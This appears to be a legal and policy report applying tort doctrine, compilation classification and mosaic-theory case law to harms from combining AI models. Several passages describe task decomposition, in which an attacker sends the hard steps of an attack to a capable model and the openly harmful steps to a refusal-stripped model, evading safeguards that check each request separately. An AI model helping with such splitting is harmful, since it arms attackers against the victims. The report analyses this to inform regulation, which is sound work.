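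The attacker's crime gives both developers a defence. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of responsibility between an earlier careless act and the injury. They make exceptions when the likelihood of that crime was the reason to take care, as when a landlord leaves a building's doors unlocked in an area with frequent burglaries. Developers have published frameworks that describe how criminals might misuse their models, so they would have trouble arguing that nobody could foresee such misuse. But whether they could have foreseen a particular combination may depend on how well known the technique was at the time.

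### The component-parts doctrine

Product liability law covers makers of parts under the component-parts doctrine. Under its most widely cited version, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a component's maker is liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. A company that sells sound, general-purpose valves doesn't have to investigate every machine its customers build.

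The reasons behind the rule apply fairly well to a capable model. Its developer can't study every system that includes it, and the person who combines the parts usually knows the most about the result. The Supreme Court of California took a similar approach in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a case about naval pumps and valves used with other companies' asbestos. The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or the manufacturer participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use.

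For a product liability claim to succeed, a court would first have to accept that an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide, but that was an early ruling by one trial court. A victim could also sue for negligence, which doesn't require the model to be a product.

### *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries*

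The US Supreme Court considered dangerous combinations in *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Several companies had sold the US Navy pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended. They delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn the men. The companies argued that they had supplied only "bare metal" and that asbestos from others had caused the harm.

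The Court had three rules to choose from. Under the strictest, which the lower appeals court had favoured, a manufacturer would have to warn whenever it could foresee that someone would use its product with a dangerous part. Under the most lenient, a manufacturer would never have to warn about parts it didn't supply. The Court rejected both and, by six votes to three, held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when:

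1. its product requires the incorporation of a part,
2. it knows or has reason to know that the integrated product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and
3. it has no reason to believe that the users will realise the danger.

A product can "require" a part because the manufacturer tells buyers to add it, because the manufacturer fits a part that will later need a similar replacement, or because the product would be useless without it. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, rejected foreseeability alone as the test because people can foreseeably use almost any product with many others. Under that test, manufacturers would have to imagine all those uses, and customers would receive so many warnings that they would miss the important ones. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, preferred the lenient rule, arguing that whoever makes the dangerous part is best placed to warn about it.

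*DeVries* applies only to maritime law, which has traditionally given sailors special protection. State courts can adopt a different rule. New York's highest court had already held in 2016 that a manufacturer must warn of dangers from another company's product if its own product needs the other one to work as intended, including when the need is economic.

### Applying the rules to two models

Under *DeVries*, the developer of the capable model would probably win. The model doesn't require a weak model to work, since almost all its customers use it without one, and its developer didn't intend it to be used for attacks. A warning would also achieve nothing, because the attacker already understands the danger and the victims, who do need a warning, never bought the model.

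The component-parts doctrine supports the same conclusion unless a court finds the model defective. A victim could argue that the model's safeguards were defective because they checked each request separately and didn't cover an obvious method of attack. The developer would reply that the model answered legitimate programming questions correctly, and that any filter strict enough to stop the attacker would have blocked honest programmers too. The outcome would probably depend on evidence about what better monitoring could have caught.

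*O'Neil* is less favorable to the developer. If the developer's model solved the difficult part of an attack that the weak model could almost never complete alone, a plaintiff could easily argue that it "contributed substantially to the harm". But the California court was describing exceptions to a rule that protects manufacturers, and it found for the equipment makers even though their products needed insulation or sealing of some kind. A court that followed the spirit of that decision might regard programming help as too general to count as a substantial contribution.

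The weak model performed the openly harmful step, which makes its original developer seem more responsible. But that developer may have trained it to refuse and lost control of it when someone else removed the refusals. Courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's substantial alteration, although they may do so if the alteration was foreseeable. Removing refusals is hard to call unforeseeable, because people routinely do it to open models.

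The person who removed the refusals and published the result would be easier to blame, because they deliberately took away a protection, and some say so on their download pages. But someone who gives a model away may not count as a commercial seller under product liability law, may live abroad, and probably lacks the money to compensate anyone. A victim's lawyer would therefore have a strong reason to pursue the capable model's developer instead, even if the developer were less to blame.

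A hacking framework fits *DeVries* better than either model does. It meets the first condition because it is useless without a model to direct it. A framework sold for testing a company's own defences might meet the second, if the seller knew that it tended to attack systems outside the test. The third would depend on the customer. A professional tester would expect the danger, but an office manager who had bought an automated security check might not.

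European law goes further in requiring manufacturers to think about combinations. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability to the victim because a third party's act contributed to the damage. But the victim still has to show that the product was defective, and the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it will exclude some of the weak models.

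## When do classification authorities treat a collection as secret although its parts are not?

US officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that deserves secrecy and that no item reveals alone. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, argued in 1991 that classifying the collection usually protects nothing, because an adversary can collect the same items. He thought that if the whole is dangerous, officials should have kept at least one of the parts secret. AI regulators would face a similar choice between restricting a ready-made combination and withholding one of its components.

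### The current rule

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying national security information. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, issued new appeal procedures under it (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, ISOO, 2026).

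Under section 1.7(e) of the order, an official may classify a compilation if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. For example, one public document might list the engineers at a naval laboratory, and another might list the people who attended a course on an unusual sonar material. A document that matched the two lists could expose a secret research project.

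An official who classifies a collection must still meet the ordinary standards for classification. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified. The official must also set a date or event for declassification, normally no more than 25 years away.

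These requirements resemble two of the conditions for a combination harm, that each component passes its own test and that the combination fails. But section 1.7(e) restricts the compilation and leaves the items public. A similar rule for AI would leave the capable model and the weak model available and restrict a product that joins them, such as a program that sends the hard parts of an attack to the capable model and the openly harmful parts to the weak one. That would help if joining the models took rare skill. In the coding experiment by Jones and colleagues, joining them took little more than a fixed way of dividing the task, so an attacker could easily recreate the restricted product.

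The order would not apply directly to most AI models because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012) bars officials from classifying independent private research done without access to related classified information, unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in the research or the researcher asks for protection. The rules are still a useful guide for release decisions, but a regulator would need separate legal authority to impose them on a company.

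### Defense Department and Navy guidance

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) explains that officials applying the compilation rule should not classify a collection merely because it gathers a lot of data, unless they can explain the damage. The collection has to reveal something new. Officials must also record each compilation decision in a classification guide, with enough detail for other staff to know what is secret, at what level and for how long.

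A regulator who followed this guidance could not restrict a model simply because many other models were already available. The regulator would have to name the combination, describe what it could do that its components couldn't, and publish the decision in a form that other developers could apply. This would rule out vague claims that a model might complete some unknown attack, but it would also miss any combination nobody had thought of.

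Another rule in the manual favours developers of general-purpose models. Officials can't classify an ordinary commercial product, even if it is a critical element of a secret system, unless someone has modified it to perform differently, but they can classify the fact that the system uses it. The manual's example is common integrated circuits that control frequencies, whose connection with a particular project is secret.

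By analogy, a general programming model would remain available even if attackers relied on it, but a version retrained for hacking might not. A developer who discovered a dangerous pairing could also release the model and keep the method of combining the two secret. That is sensible when the method is hard to find, but it offers little protection against task decomposition, which researchers have described publicly since at least 2023.

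The manual also tells officials to look for associations with information that is already public, and to consider whether classification can effectively protect the information. One of its lists of questions includes whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". Better tools for combining facts can therefore make an old item sensitive, just as an improved weak model can make an old capable model more dangerous. Officials must review their guides at least every five years, and sooner after significant changes, though five years would be far too long to wait between reviews of AI models.

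The Department of the Navy (2019) recognises in its instructions for classifiers that readers often compile information themselves. Each search of a database can create a new collection, and data-mining tools make it easy to connect items posted online. The Navy therefore requires its classifiers to identify in advance which unclassified items would reveal a secret if someone compiled them. But restricting the Navy's own copy of a compilation achieves little if anyone can make the same one.

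The Navy had already pushed classifiers in this direction in 2008, citing the large volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, warned that classification by compilation is open to misuse because it depends on even more subjective judgements than ordinary classification. The 2025 manual's instruction not to rely on volume alone partly addresses this concern, but officials still have to judge what a stranger could infer from a collection.

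### Quist's case against classifying compilations

Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a report for the US Department of Energy, argues as follows:

1. When officials leave an item unclassified, they have decided that they don't need to keep it from an adversary.
2. An adversary can therefore obtain every unclassified item.
3. An adversary who has all the items can put them together without seeing the government's own compilation.
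4. So if the compilation would reveal a secret, officials can protect that secret only by classifying at least one of the items.

The argument rests on the Department of Energy's keystone principle, which forbids dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares the secret to a jigsaw puzzle. Officials can release many of the pieces but must hold back one or more key pieces so that nobody can complete the picture. In this report, a key piece is a component needed to assemble the harmful whole.

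In an example from Quist, the Defense Department sometimes treated the title of each secret military research project as unclassified but classified a list of the titles, because the list showed where research was heading. Quist argues that if those trends need protection, some of the titles do too, since an adversary could otherwise collect the titles and see the same trends.

In 1956 a committee appointed by the Secretary of Defense criticised the classification of compilations of unclassified information as an attempt to keep secret what could no longer be withheld. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, told its classifiers that such compilations are unclassified. Quist adds that pointless classification costs money and makes people take the whole system less seriously.

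For AI, the key-piece principle would mean withholding one of the models that a harmful combination requires. If an attack needs both Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, withholding either would prevent it, and the principle doesn't determine which to withhold. If any of five weak models could take Llama's place, none of the five is a key piece, and a regulator would have to withhold all five or restrict Opus.

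Quist wants officials to identify the key pieces when they first write the guidance for a programme. A single agency can do this because it knows its own secrets and controls most of the parts. No AI developer is in that position, because other companies decide when to release their own models, and some of those models don't exist yet.

Quist's principle may also restrict more than Section 1.7(e), the rule it would replace. Section 1.7(e) lets the government publish every item and keep only the collection secret. Under Quist's principle, the government may classify an item that a member of the public needs on its own. Withholding Opus would likewise deprive many honest programmers of a useful model to stop the few people who would combine it with another one.

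### What the compiler adds

Quist accepts that some compilations are properly secret. He distinguishes a mere collection from one to which the compiler has added something of substance. A clerk can make a table of distances between cities from public road maps, or put a list of names and addresses in alphabetical order. The result is convenient, but it contains no new information about the subject. A scientific handbook does add information, because an expert has judged which measurements are reliable, and so does a review article that evaluates earlier studies.

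Officials may classify an expert compilation if the added judgement is itself secret, or if associating it with the original items reveals a secret. Quist treats association separately from compilation. For example, an ordinary material may be unclassified while its use in a particular weapon is secret. Section 1.7(e) of the current order also requires a new association, so Quist disagrees with the order only about associations that an expert could work out from the public items.

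The distinction is useful for AI. A web page that links to ten existing models is just a collection, and removing it would accomplish little. A hacking framework, by contrast, contains its designer's judgement about which steps to take, which model to use and how to recover from errors. Under Quist's rule, a regulator could restrict the framework even if every model it used stayed available. The regulator would still need evidence that the framework's design added something dangerous that users could not easily get elsewhere.

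Quist then considers an exception for compilations that take a lot of work. Officials sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could eventually produce, because secrecy forces the adversary to spend time and money. The Manhattan Project used 15 person-years of work as a guideline. The same reasoning could apply to a huge collection of public facts, which might take a foreign intelligence agency years to assemble.

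Quist rejects this exception when the work requires no expertise. He points out that in copyright law most courts did not protect a collection merely because it had taken a lot of effort, and that trade secret law took a similar view. The comparison is weak because copyright law decides who may profit from a work, whereas classification is supposed to prevent damage. If a collection saves an enemy five years, the damage can be serious even if the work it saved them was entirely clerical.

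The AI frameworks that Britain's cyber security agency described in 2026 mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Without a "substantial effort" exception, a regulator would ignore those savings unless the frameworks also contained expert judgement. A sensible test should count them, because lower costs allow more people to attack more targets.

Quist also tells classifiers to assume that the reader is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information the government has released, and to treat an item as secret if such a reader could use it to infer a secret. For a model release, the equivalent would assume a skilled attacker who has every public model and knows how to combine them. This is stricter than testing the model alone, and it doesn't let the developer choose a convenient baseline, as a test with a few chosen partner models would.

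Assuming that the attacker is an expert can also lead an assessor to overlook help for novices, which is one of the main dangers that developers test for. If the imagined attacker already has all the relevant skill, a model that turns novices into competent attackers seems to add nothing. An assessor should therefore consider both experts, who are more likely to find the hidden combination, and novices, who may gain more from having it ready-made.

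### Do zero damages add up to zero?

Quist also argues numerically that a collection of unclassified items shouldn't be classified. Suppose that releasing an item classified Confidential, the lowest level, does 1 unit of damage. Releasing an unclassified item does 0 units by definition, so releasing any number of them also does 0.

This assumes that the damage from releasing several documents is the sum of the damage from each. Suppose one document gives the route of a weapons convoy and another gives its departure time. Each does no damage alone, so the sum is 0, but together they would let someone plan an ambush that does 10 units of damage. Interactions between AI models have the same structure.

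Quist could reply that an official must judge each document by what an expert could infer from it together with everything already public. If the route is public, releasing the departure time does 10 units of damage, so the time was not harmless and the sum is correctly 0 + 10. But the argument then no longer shows that harmless items make a harmless whole. It implies that officials must classify whichever document they consider second, even if it would have been harmless had they considered it first. This is the same as the last-release rule for AI models, and it depends on order in the same way.

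In a footnote, Quist identifies a different problem with weighing risks against benefits, which is that the risks of several items may add up while their benefits overlap. Suppose ten documents each carry 1 unit of risk, and any one of them gives the public the same 2 units of benefit. Each document passes when judged alone, but releasing all ten creates 10 units of risk for only 2 units of benefit. The same could happen with ten AI models that give honest users the same benefit but each give attackers a different missing skill. An assessor who credited each model with the full benefit would approve all ten.

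### The missile-silo puzzle

In 1982 a classification specialist named E. Smith described a hypothetical rule under which the location of one US missile silo was unclassified but the locations of all 500 were classified. Smith asked how an official should classify a list of 23 locations, or of 498 or 499. The rule does not cover partial lists. Leaving a list of 499 unclassified would be absurd because an enemy would be missing only one location, but there is no obvious point between 1 and 499 at which the list becomes secret.

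Classifying a collection of unclassified items is less puzzling if each item can still do some harm. An official may leave one location unclassified because revealing it would do too little damage to justify secrecy. If revealing each location did 0.01 units of damage on Quist's scale, revealing 100 would do 1 unit and the list would become Confidential. Revealing all 500 would do 5 units. This would give a clear threshold for classifying the list, but only if someone could measure a hundredth of a unit of damage to national security.

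The executive order doesn't set a threshold either. A list of 23 silos contains more locations than a list of one, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a new relationship between the silos. A complete list also reveals that there are no other silos. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Quist cites, allows officials to classify the fact that information is complete. That could explain why a list of all 500 locations is treated differently from a list of 499, but it doesn't explain why the list of 499 should be public.

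Quist's own rule doesn't avoid the difficulty. If the full list is secret, he would have officials classify some of the individual locations, but they would still have to decide how many. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 guidance on production and shipping records, officials had to classify enough records that nobody could assemble a revealing total from the rest. To do the same for the 500 silo locations, officials would have to choose the number that is dangerous to reveal. If they chose 400, they could publish at most 399 and would have to hide at least 101.

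Real classifiers have had the same trouble. A later version of Quist's essay, also titled *Classification of Compilations of Information*, discusses guides for communications security equipment that treated individual inventory reports as unclassified but a "substantially complete" list as classified. The essay lists 75%, 85%, 95% and 99% as possible meanings of that phrase. The staff who apply such a guide have no authority to make new classification decisions, but they must make one whenever they decide what "substantially complete" means.

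Quist found a further problem with adding up items that are already classified. He supposed that a Secret item did 100 units of damage and a Confidential item did one, so 100 different Confidential items would together be classified Secret. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could then read one report with 60 items and another with 50. Each report would be permitted, but after reading both the employee would know Secret information. Quist considered the rule sound in theory but recommended against adopting it. The Defense Department's 2025 manual does allow items at one level to be classified at a higher level when combined.

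In AI, the closest parallel to the silo puzzle is a series of similar releases that each add a little risk. A regulator who has approved 22 tools for finding software flaws will struggle to justify rejecting a 23rd. Publishing a limit in advance would at least let developers plan, though the exact number would be somewhat arbitrary.

### When the pieces are already public

Officials may learn that a piece of information is key only after they have released it. Quist recommends that they then revise their guidance and classify it, but the order restricts this. Once the government has properly declassified and released information, an agency can reclassify it only if it can reasonably be recovered without drawing undue attention to it. The agency head must also personally approve reclassifying each document as necessary to prevent significant damage.

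The Department of Defense's definition of recovery requires that officials know most of the recipients, can contact them, and can retrieve all forms of the information from them. If the information was in a public archive, officials must be able to withdraw it without significant public notice.

Applied to AI models, this test would separate open weights, which nobody can recall, from hosted models, although people would still keep the answers a hosted model had already given them. A rule based on recoverability would therefore require more caution before releasing open weights than before releasing a hosted model, where more could be corrected afterward.

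### Four court cases

Quist describes four disputes over FOIA requests for government compilations. He reads the results as largely consistent with his rule, but some fit it poorly.

*Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976) concerned indexes of technical reports whose titles were unclassified, although some of the reports were secret. The Defense Department had published the indexes for several years before it began classifying them, on the theory that they revealed the direction of military research. A federal district court ordered it to release all the unclassified entries, which meant every title, so the department released the whole document. The court never decided whether the compilation had been properly classified, so the case's result supports Quist more than its reasoning does.

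A court that treated AI models as this court treated the titles would examine each one separately and allow all that passed. It would allow the release of both the capable model and the weak model without considering what they could do together.

In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), the requester asked for a list of the titles of memoranda on national security policy. The council refused to release even the unclassified titles. Its staff argued that the full list would show foreign analysts which issues worried the government and how the president dealt with them. The court upheld the refusal, but left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order and edited form.

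Quist concludes that the dates and chronological order added substantive information. They did reveal when the government had worked on each issue, but putting titles in date order is clerical work, much like making the alphabetical list that he considers a mere collection. The case fits the executive order's test better than Quist's test, because the sequence revealed a relationship that the separate titles didn't. For a model release, the equivalent of scrambling the list would be to remove whatever makes the combination work, such as a tool connection or a detailed guide, and release the rest.

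*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) raised the problem of separate requests most directly. A newspaper reporter asked for four readiness ratings for each of the Army's 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial judge ordered the release, reasoning that different people could each request one unit's ratings and then combine them. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and stopped supplying ratings.

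The appeals court reversed the decision. It accepted statements from three generals that the Army had always considered the information classified, and it deferred heavily to the Army's interpretation of its own regulation. It also accepted that the compilation had an "added factor" of sensitivity. Quist argues that this added factor makes the decision compatible with his rule. But he remarks that the supposed factor, the Army's combat potential, was only what a reader could deduce from the individual ratings. On that reading, the court allowed the Army to classify a mere collection.

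Immediately after first refusing the request, the Army changed its regulation to make the ratings of a single unit Confidential. This change followed Quist's logic more closely than the court's decision did. It addressed the judge's point about separate requests, but it also made all 168 individual sets of ratings classified.

The judge's point applies strongly to AI, because an attacker who can't get a whole attack from one model can request each part from a different model or through a different account. The Army's reply depended on one organisation seeing all the requests, which no AI developer does. A rule that permits each part but forbids the whole therefore needs either shared monitoring or a limit on one of the parts.

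*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) concerned the same series of bulletins as *Florence*. The department had again classified them as compilations, and a district court approved. The appeals court accepted that a compilation can be classified even if its parts are not, but sent the case back for more facts, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue available in public libraries. By then, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of the information. The requesters argued that it could edit the old bulletins in the same way, but the district court refused to order this.

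This decision offers a better procedure for AI than a simple ruling for or against compilation. A regulator who wanted to restrict a model because of the harm it could do in combination with others would first have to establish how much of that combination was already public. The developer could then ask whether a version without the dangerous ability would be safe to release. However, removing an ability from a model is harder than removing information from a bulletin, because the same programming skill may support both honest and harmful work.

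### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly from Wisconsin, from publishing an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no degree in science, said he had compiled the article from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons.

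The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act's category of "restricted data" covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private person works it out independently. Lawyers often call such information "born secret". Quist notes that the act, unlike the executive orders on classification, does not explicitly require the information to be under government control.

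The government argued that the article was dangerous even if every fact in it was already public, because nobody had published certain concepts together before. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to a bomb, since building one requires enormous resources, but found that it contained important concepts that were not public. He thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly barring it would limit the magazine's freedom of speech.

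Quist's principles support arguments both for and against classifying the article. Morland selected, checked and connected the facts, so the article was more than a clerical collection. But if a journalist without scientific training could work out the design from available material, a foreign weapons scientist probably could too. If so, the government had already lost control of the key information, and publishing the article could only save other countries some time. The judge considered that saving important, although Quist would not count effort alone as a reason to classify.

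The government's case weakened within months. A researcher working with the magazine's side found reports containing sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos. Officials removed the reports and said they had declassified them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a letter to a US senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

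The appeals court therefore never decided whether the government could suppress a new combination of public facts. The injunction had bound one magazine for about six months while other people remained free to assemble the same pieces. Stopping one AI release would have the same weakness if another developer could soon offer a substitute. The delay might still be worthwhile if defenders used it to repair vulnerable software. It might also last longer, since training a capable model usually takes far more money and equipment than writing a letter.

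The lawsuit also drew attention to Morland's article and suggested that its account was broadly right. The Defense Department now forbids its staff to confirm the accuracy of classified information that has leaked. A developer that withholds a model because combining it with another company's model could cause harm faces a similar problem. A detailed public explanation would let outsiders check the decision, but attackers would also learn from it which combination to try.

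## How have courts judged the mosaic argument for government secrecy, and what do critics say?

US courts have usually accepted the mosaic argument, often without asking exactly how an adversary would fit the pieces together. The government has occasionally lost, as when it tried to withhold every record of a certain kind without examining each one. The argument's main critics agree that harmless-looking facts can be revealing when combined. They object that agencies can use the same reasoning to withhold nearly any fact, and that judges who defer too readily can't tell a sound claim from a weak one.

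### Marchetti, Halkin and Sims

Victor Marchetti worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1955 to 1969 and signed an agreement not to reveal classified information without permission. In March 1972, after resigning, he offered publishers an account of his experiences. The government sued, saying the account contained classified information. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the CIA's right to review his writings before publication. The CIA could block only classified information that was not already public, and it had to reply within 30 days.

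The Fourth Circuit used mosaic reasoning to decide who should judge what is secret. An item that looks trivial may matter a great deal to someone who knows many related items, and the court thought judges could never learn enough about foreign intelligence to recognize such items. A judge could therefore check whether an item was classified and whether it was already public, but not whether it deserved classification. The court did not let the CIA censor unclassified facts on the basis of what they might reveal together. Judge Craven agreed with the result but rejected a rule that judges may never review a classification. He would have presumed that officials had classified an item reasonably and made the challenger prove otherwise.

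The CIA's later retreat gives some reason to doubt its first judgement. The government demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's book, and the CIA reduced this to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. Some of the 171 abandoned deletions may have been bargaining concessions. But if the CIA had believed that all 339 deletions protected important secrets, it would have had trouble giving up half of them.

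In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued government officials, alleging that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep military and diplomatic secrets out of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs replied that they only needed to know whether the NSA had acquired their messages, and that a yes or no would not reveal how it had done so.

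The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained how admitting some interceptions could reveal which routes the NSA was monitoring. Suppose a foreign group had corresponded with ten of the plaintiffs by several routes, and the NSA admitted intercepting messages from only four. The group could compare the routes used by those four with the routes used by the other six, work out which were being monitored and switch to a safer one. The judges compared intelligence work in the computer age to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous-looking pieces, and quoted the passage from *Marchetti* about trivial items. They also read the government's secret statements before ruling in its favour.

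This is a better argument than the general one in *Marchetti* because it identifies who would make the inference, what they would already know and what they would learn. But the ruling hurt the plaintiffs badly, because they couldn't prove their case without the answer.

The trial judge had ordered the government to answer about one of the two surveillance programmes, because a Senate investigation had already made so much of it public. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Bazelon objected that the panel had ignored these disclosures and not weighed the plaintiffs' constitutional rights. He also found it odd that, under FOIA, a member of the public with no special need for a record would get a more thorough review than someone who needed the same information to sue over illegal surveillance.

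The Supreme Court considered the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA had paid for research on controlling human behaviour under the code name MKULTRA. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part, some without knowing that the CIA was involved. The experiments killed at least two people. In 1977 a lawyer, John Sims, and a doctor, Sidney Wolfe, asked for the names of the institutions and researchers. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts and named the 59 institutions that agreed to be identified, but withheld the names of the other 21 and of all the researchers.

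The Supreme Court upheld both refusals. A 1947 law made the CIA's director responsible for protecting intelligence sources, and the Court decided that the researchers were sources even if nobody had promised them confidentiality. The mosaic argument applied to the institutions, because the director could reasonably conclude that someone familiar with the field could work out who had done the research from where it was done. The Court thought the director deserved great deference because he, unlike judges, knew the whole picture. It added that even explaining why something must stay secret could give useful information to a foreign intelligence service.

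That last point makes a mosaic claim much harder to check. In *Halkin*, the public could at least follow the reasoning from an admission to a monitored route. If an agency can withhold that reasoning too, an outsider has nothing to dispute. Justices Marshall and Brennan agreed with the outcome but thought the Court had defined intelligence sources far too broadly. They noted that the CIA had chosen not to rely on the FOIA exemption for properly classified information, which requires courts to decide for themselves whether the classification is valid.

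### Wider use after September 2001

According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the government has made mosaic claims against FOIA requests increasingly often since the attacks of September 2001. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice*, civil liberties groups asked for the names of people the government had detained while investigating the attacks, along with the date and place of each arrest, the charges, and the names of the detainees' lawyers. A trial judge ordered the government to release the names of the detainees and lawyers.

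In 2003 the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision 2–1. It accepted that a complete list would give terrorist groups a composite picture of the investigation, including which of their members the government had found and which it had missed. Detainees could reveal their own names, and the government had already released some, but the majority said scattered disclosures are less useful than a full list. As in the missile-silo puzzle, a complete list also shows that nothing is missing. Judge Tatel, dissenting, thought the majority had deferred uncritically to vague claims about broad categories of information.

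The decision applied the exemption for law enforcement records whose release could interfere with an investigation, not the one for classified information, so mosaic reasoning now protected information that nobody had classified. The Department of Justice cites the case in its legal guidance as an example of deference to the executive on national security.

Two other appeals courts disagreed with each other about whether the government could close deportation hearings. Ten days after the September 11 attacks, the chief immigration judge ordered his colleagues to exclude the press and the public from all hearings of "special interest" to the investigation. The government argued that ordinary details from these hearings, such as how someone had entered the country, could help terrorists work out the government's methods.

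In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit ruled against the blanket closure. It held that the public has a constitutional right to attend deportation hearings, so the government needed a strong reason to close them and could close no more than necessary. The judges accepted that disclosing some details might be dangerous, but thought immigration judges could deal with that one hearing at a time. They also noted that the detainees and their lawyers could describe the hearings to reporters anyway. They worried that the mosaic argument had no limit, because the government could use it to justify secrecy on any matter remotely connected with national security.

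Less than two months later, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, the Third Circuit upheld the same policy by two votes to one. It found no constitutional right to attend the hearings, so the government didn't have to justify each closure. The majority was also reluctant to question the government's account of the danger. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003, which left the disagreement unresolved.

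The two courts considered much the same warning from the FBI, and their disagreement came largely from who had to prove what. AI regulation involves the same choice. If a developer must prove that a model is harmless in every possible combination, almost no release will qualify. Most models will pass if a regulator must instead identify a particular dangerous combination, including some that are dangerous in combinations nobody has yet noticed.

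### Pozen's three objections

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, wrote the first detailed study of these cases, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He considers the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies and courts apply it in ways that are unfalsifiable, too broad and open to abuse.

In *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 WNYC Studios radio interview, Pozen explained that the government's mosaic argument is nearly impossible to rebut because it typically refers to unknown adversaries who might use a piece of information in unknown ways. A lack of harm can't count against the argument either, because the agency can say that the adversary is still missing another piece if it released the record, or that secrecy worked if it withheld it.

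In *Halkin*, for example, the plaintiffs argued that the government had not damaged national security by admitting in an earlier case, *Jabara v. Kelley*, that the NSA had acquired six of one man's messages. The D.C. Circuit replied that the government may decide to disclose something in one case and refuse in another. That is legally reasonable, since the circumstances may differ, but it left the plaintiffs unable to use the most relevant evidence they had.

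The objection that mosaic claims reach too far applies most clearly to *North Jersey*, which Pozen called perhaps the most egregious example. The government and the court applied the theory to all the special-interest hearings at once, without considering what any particular hearing might reveal. The court also wrote that it could not see the mosaic. Pozen found this strange and wondered why a court should be less able to see it than anyone else.

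Without a limit, the mosaic argument would justify withholding almost any fact. Suppose that one in every 10,000 pairs of facts reveals something sensitive. If 1,000 facts are already public, a new fact forms 1,000 new pairs, and the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 10%. If 50,000 facts are public, the chance is over 99%, assuming that the pairs are independent. So an official who says only that a fact could be revealing when combined with another is almost certainly right, but the same is true of nearly every fact. The official needs to identify the other fact and show how much harm the combination would do.

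Agencies have also used mosaic reasoning outside national security. In *Arieff v. Department of the Navy* (1982), as the Department of Justice reported, a trial court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs that Congress's official doctors had dispensed. The records didn't name any patients, but the court thought that someone who knew what the drugs were for could work out intimate details of patients' care. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit was stricter, holding that a mere possibility of identifying someone's condition was not enough. Judges can assess a mosaic claim about medicine, perhaps more easily because they don't need to know the secrets of a foreign intelligence service.

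Pozen's third objection is that agencies may be tempted to use the mosaic argument when they know their reasons for secrecy are weak. Bad faith is hard to prove, but agencies do sometimes withhold records that plainly don't need protection. Perlin's *Defense and Deference* (2020) describes a *Washington Post* lawsuit for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Defense Department withheld many of the documents on security grounds. Seven years into the case, a court-appointed expert questioned a sample of these decisions, and the department released numerous documents, including one that contained the text of an Associated Press news report.

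This wasn't a mosaic case, and carelessness may explain it better than dishonesty. But an agency could have used a mosaic argument to justify keeping even the news report secret, by saying that having a copy showed what interested its staff. The Supreme Court used a similar example in *Sims*, saying that revealing the CIA's subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal could make the journal less useful as a source. The argument is plausible for an obscure journal and much weaker for a wire-service story about a famous event, but the mosaic theory itself provides no way to distinguish the two.

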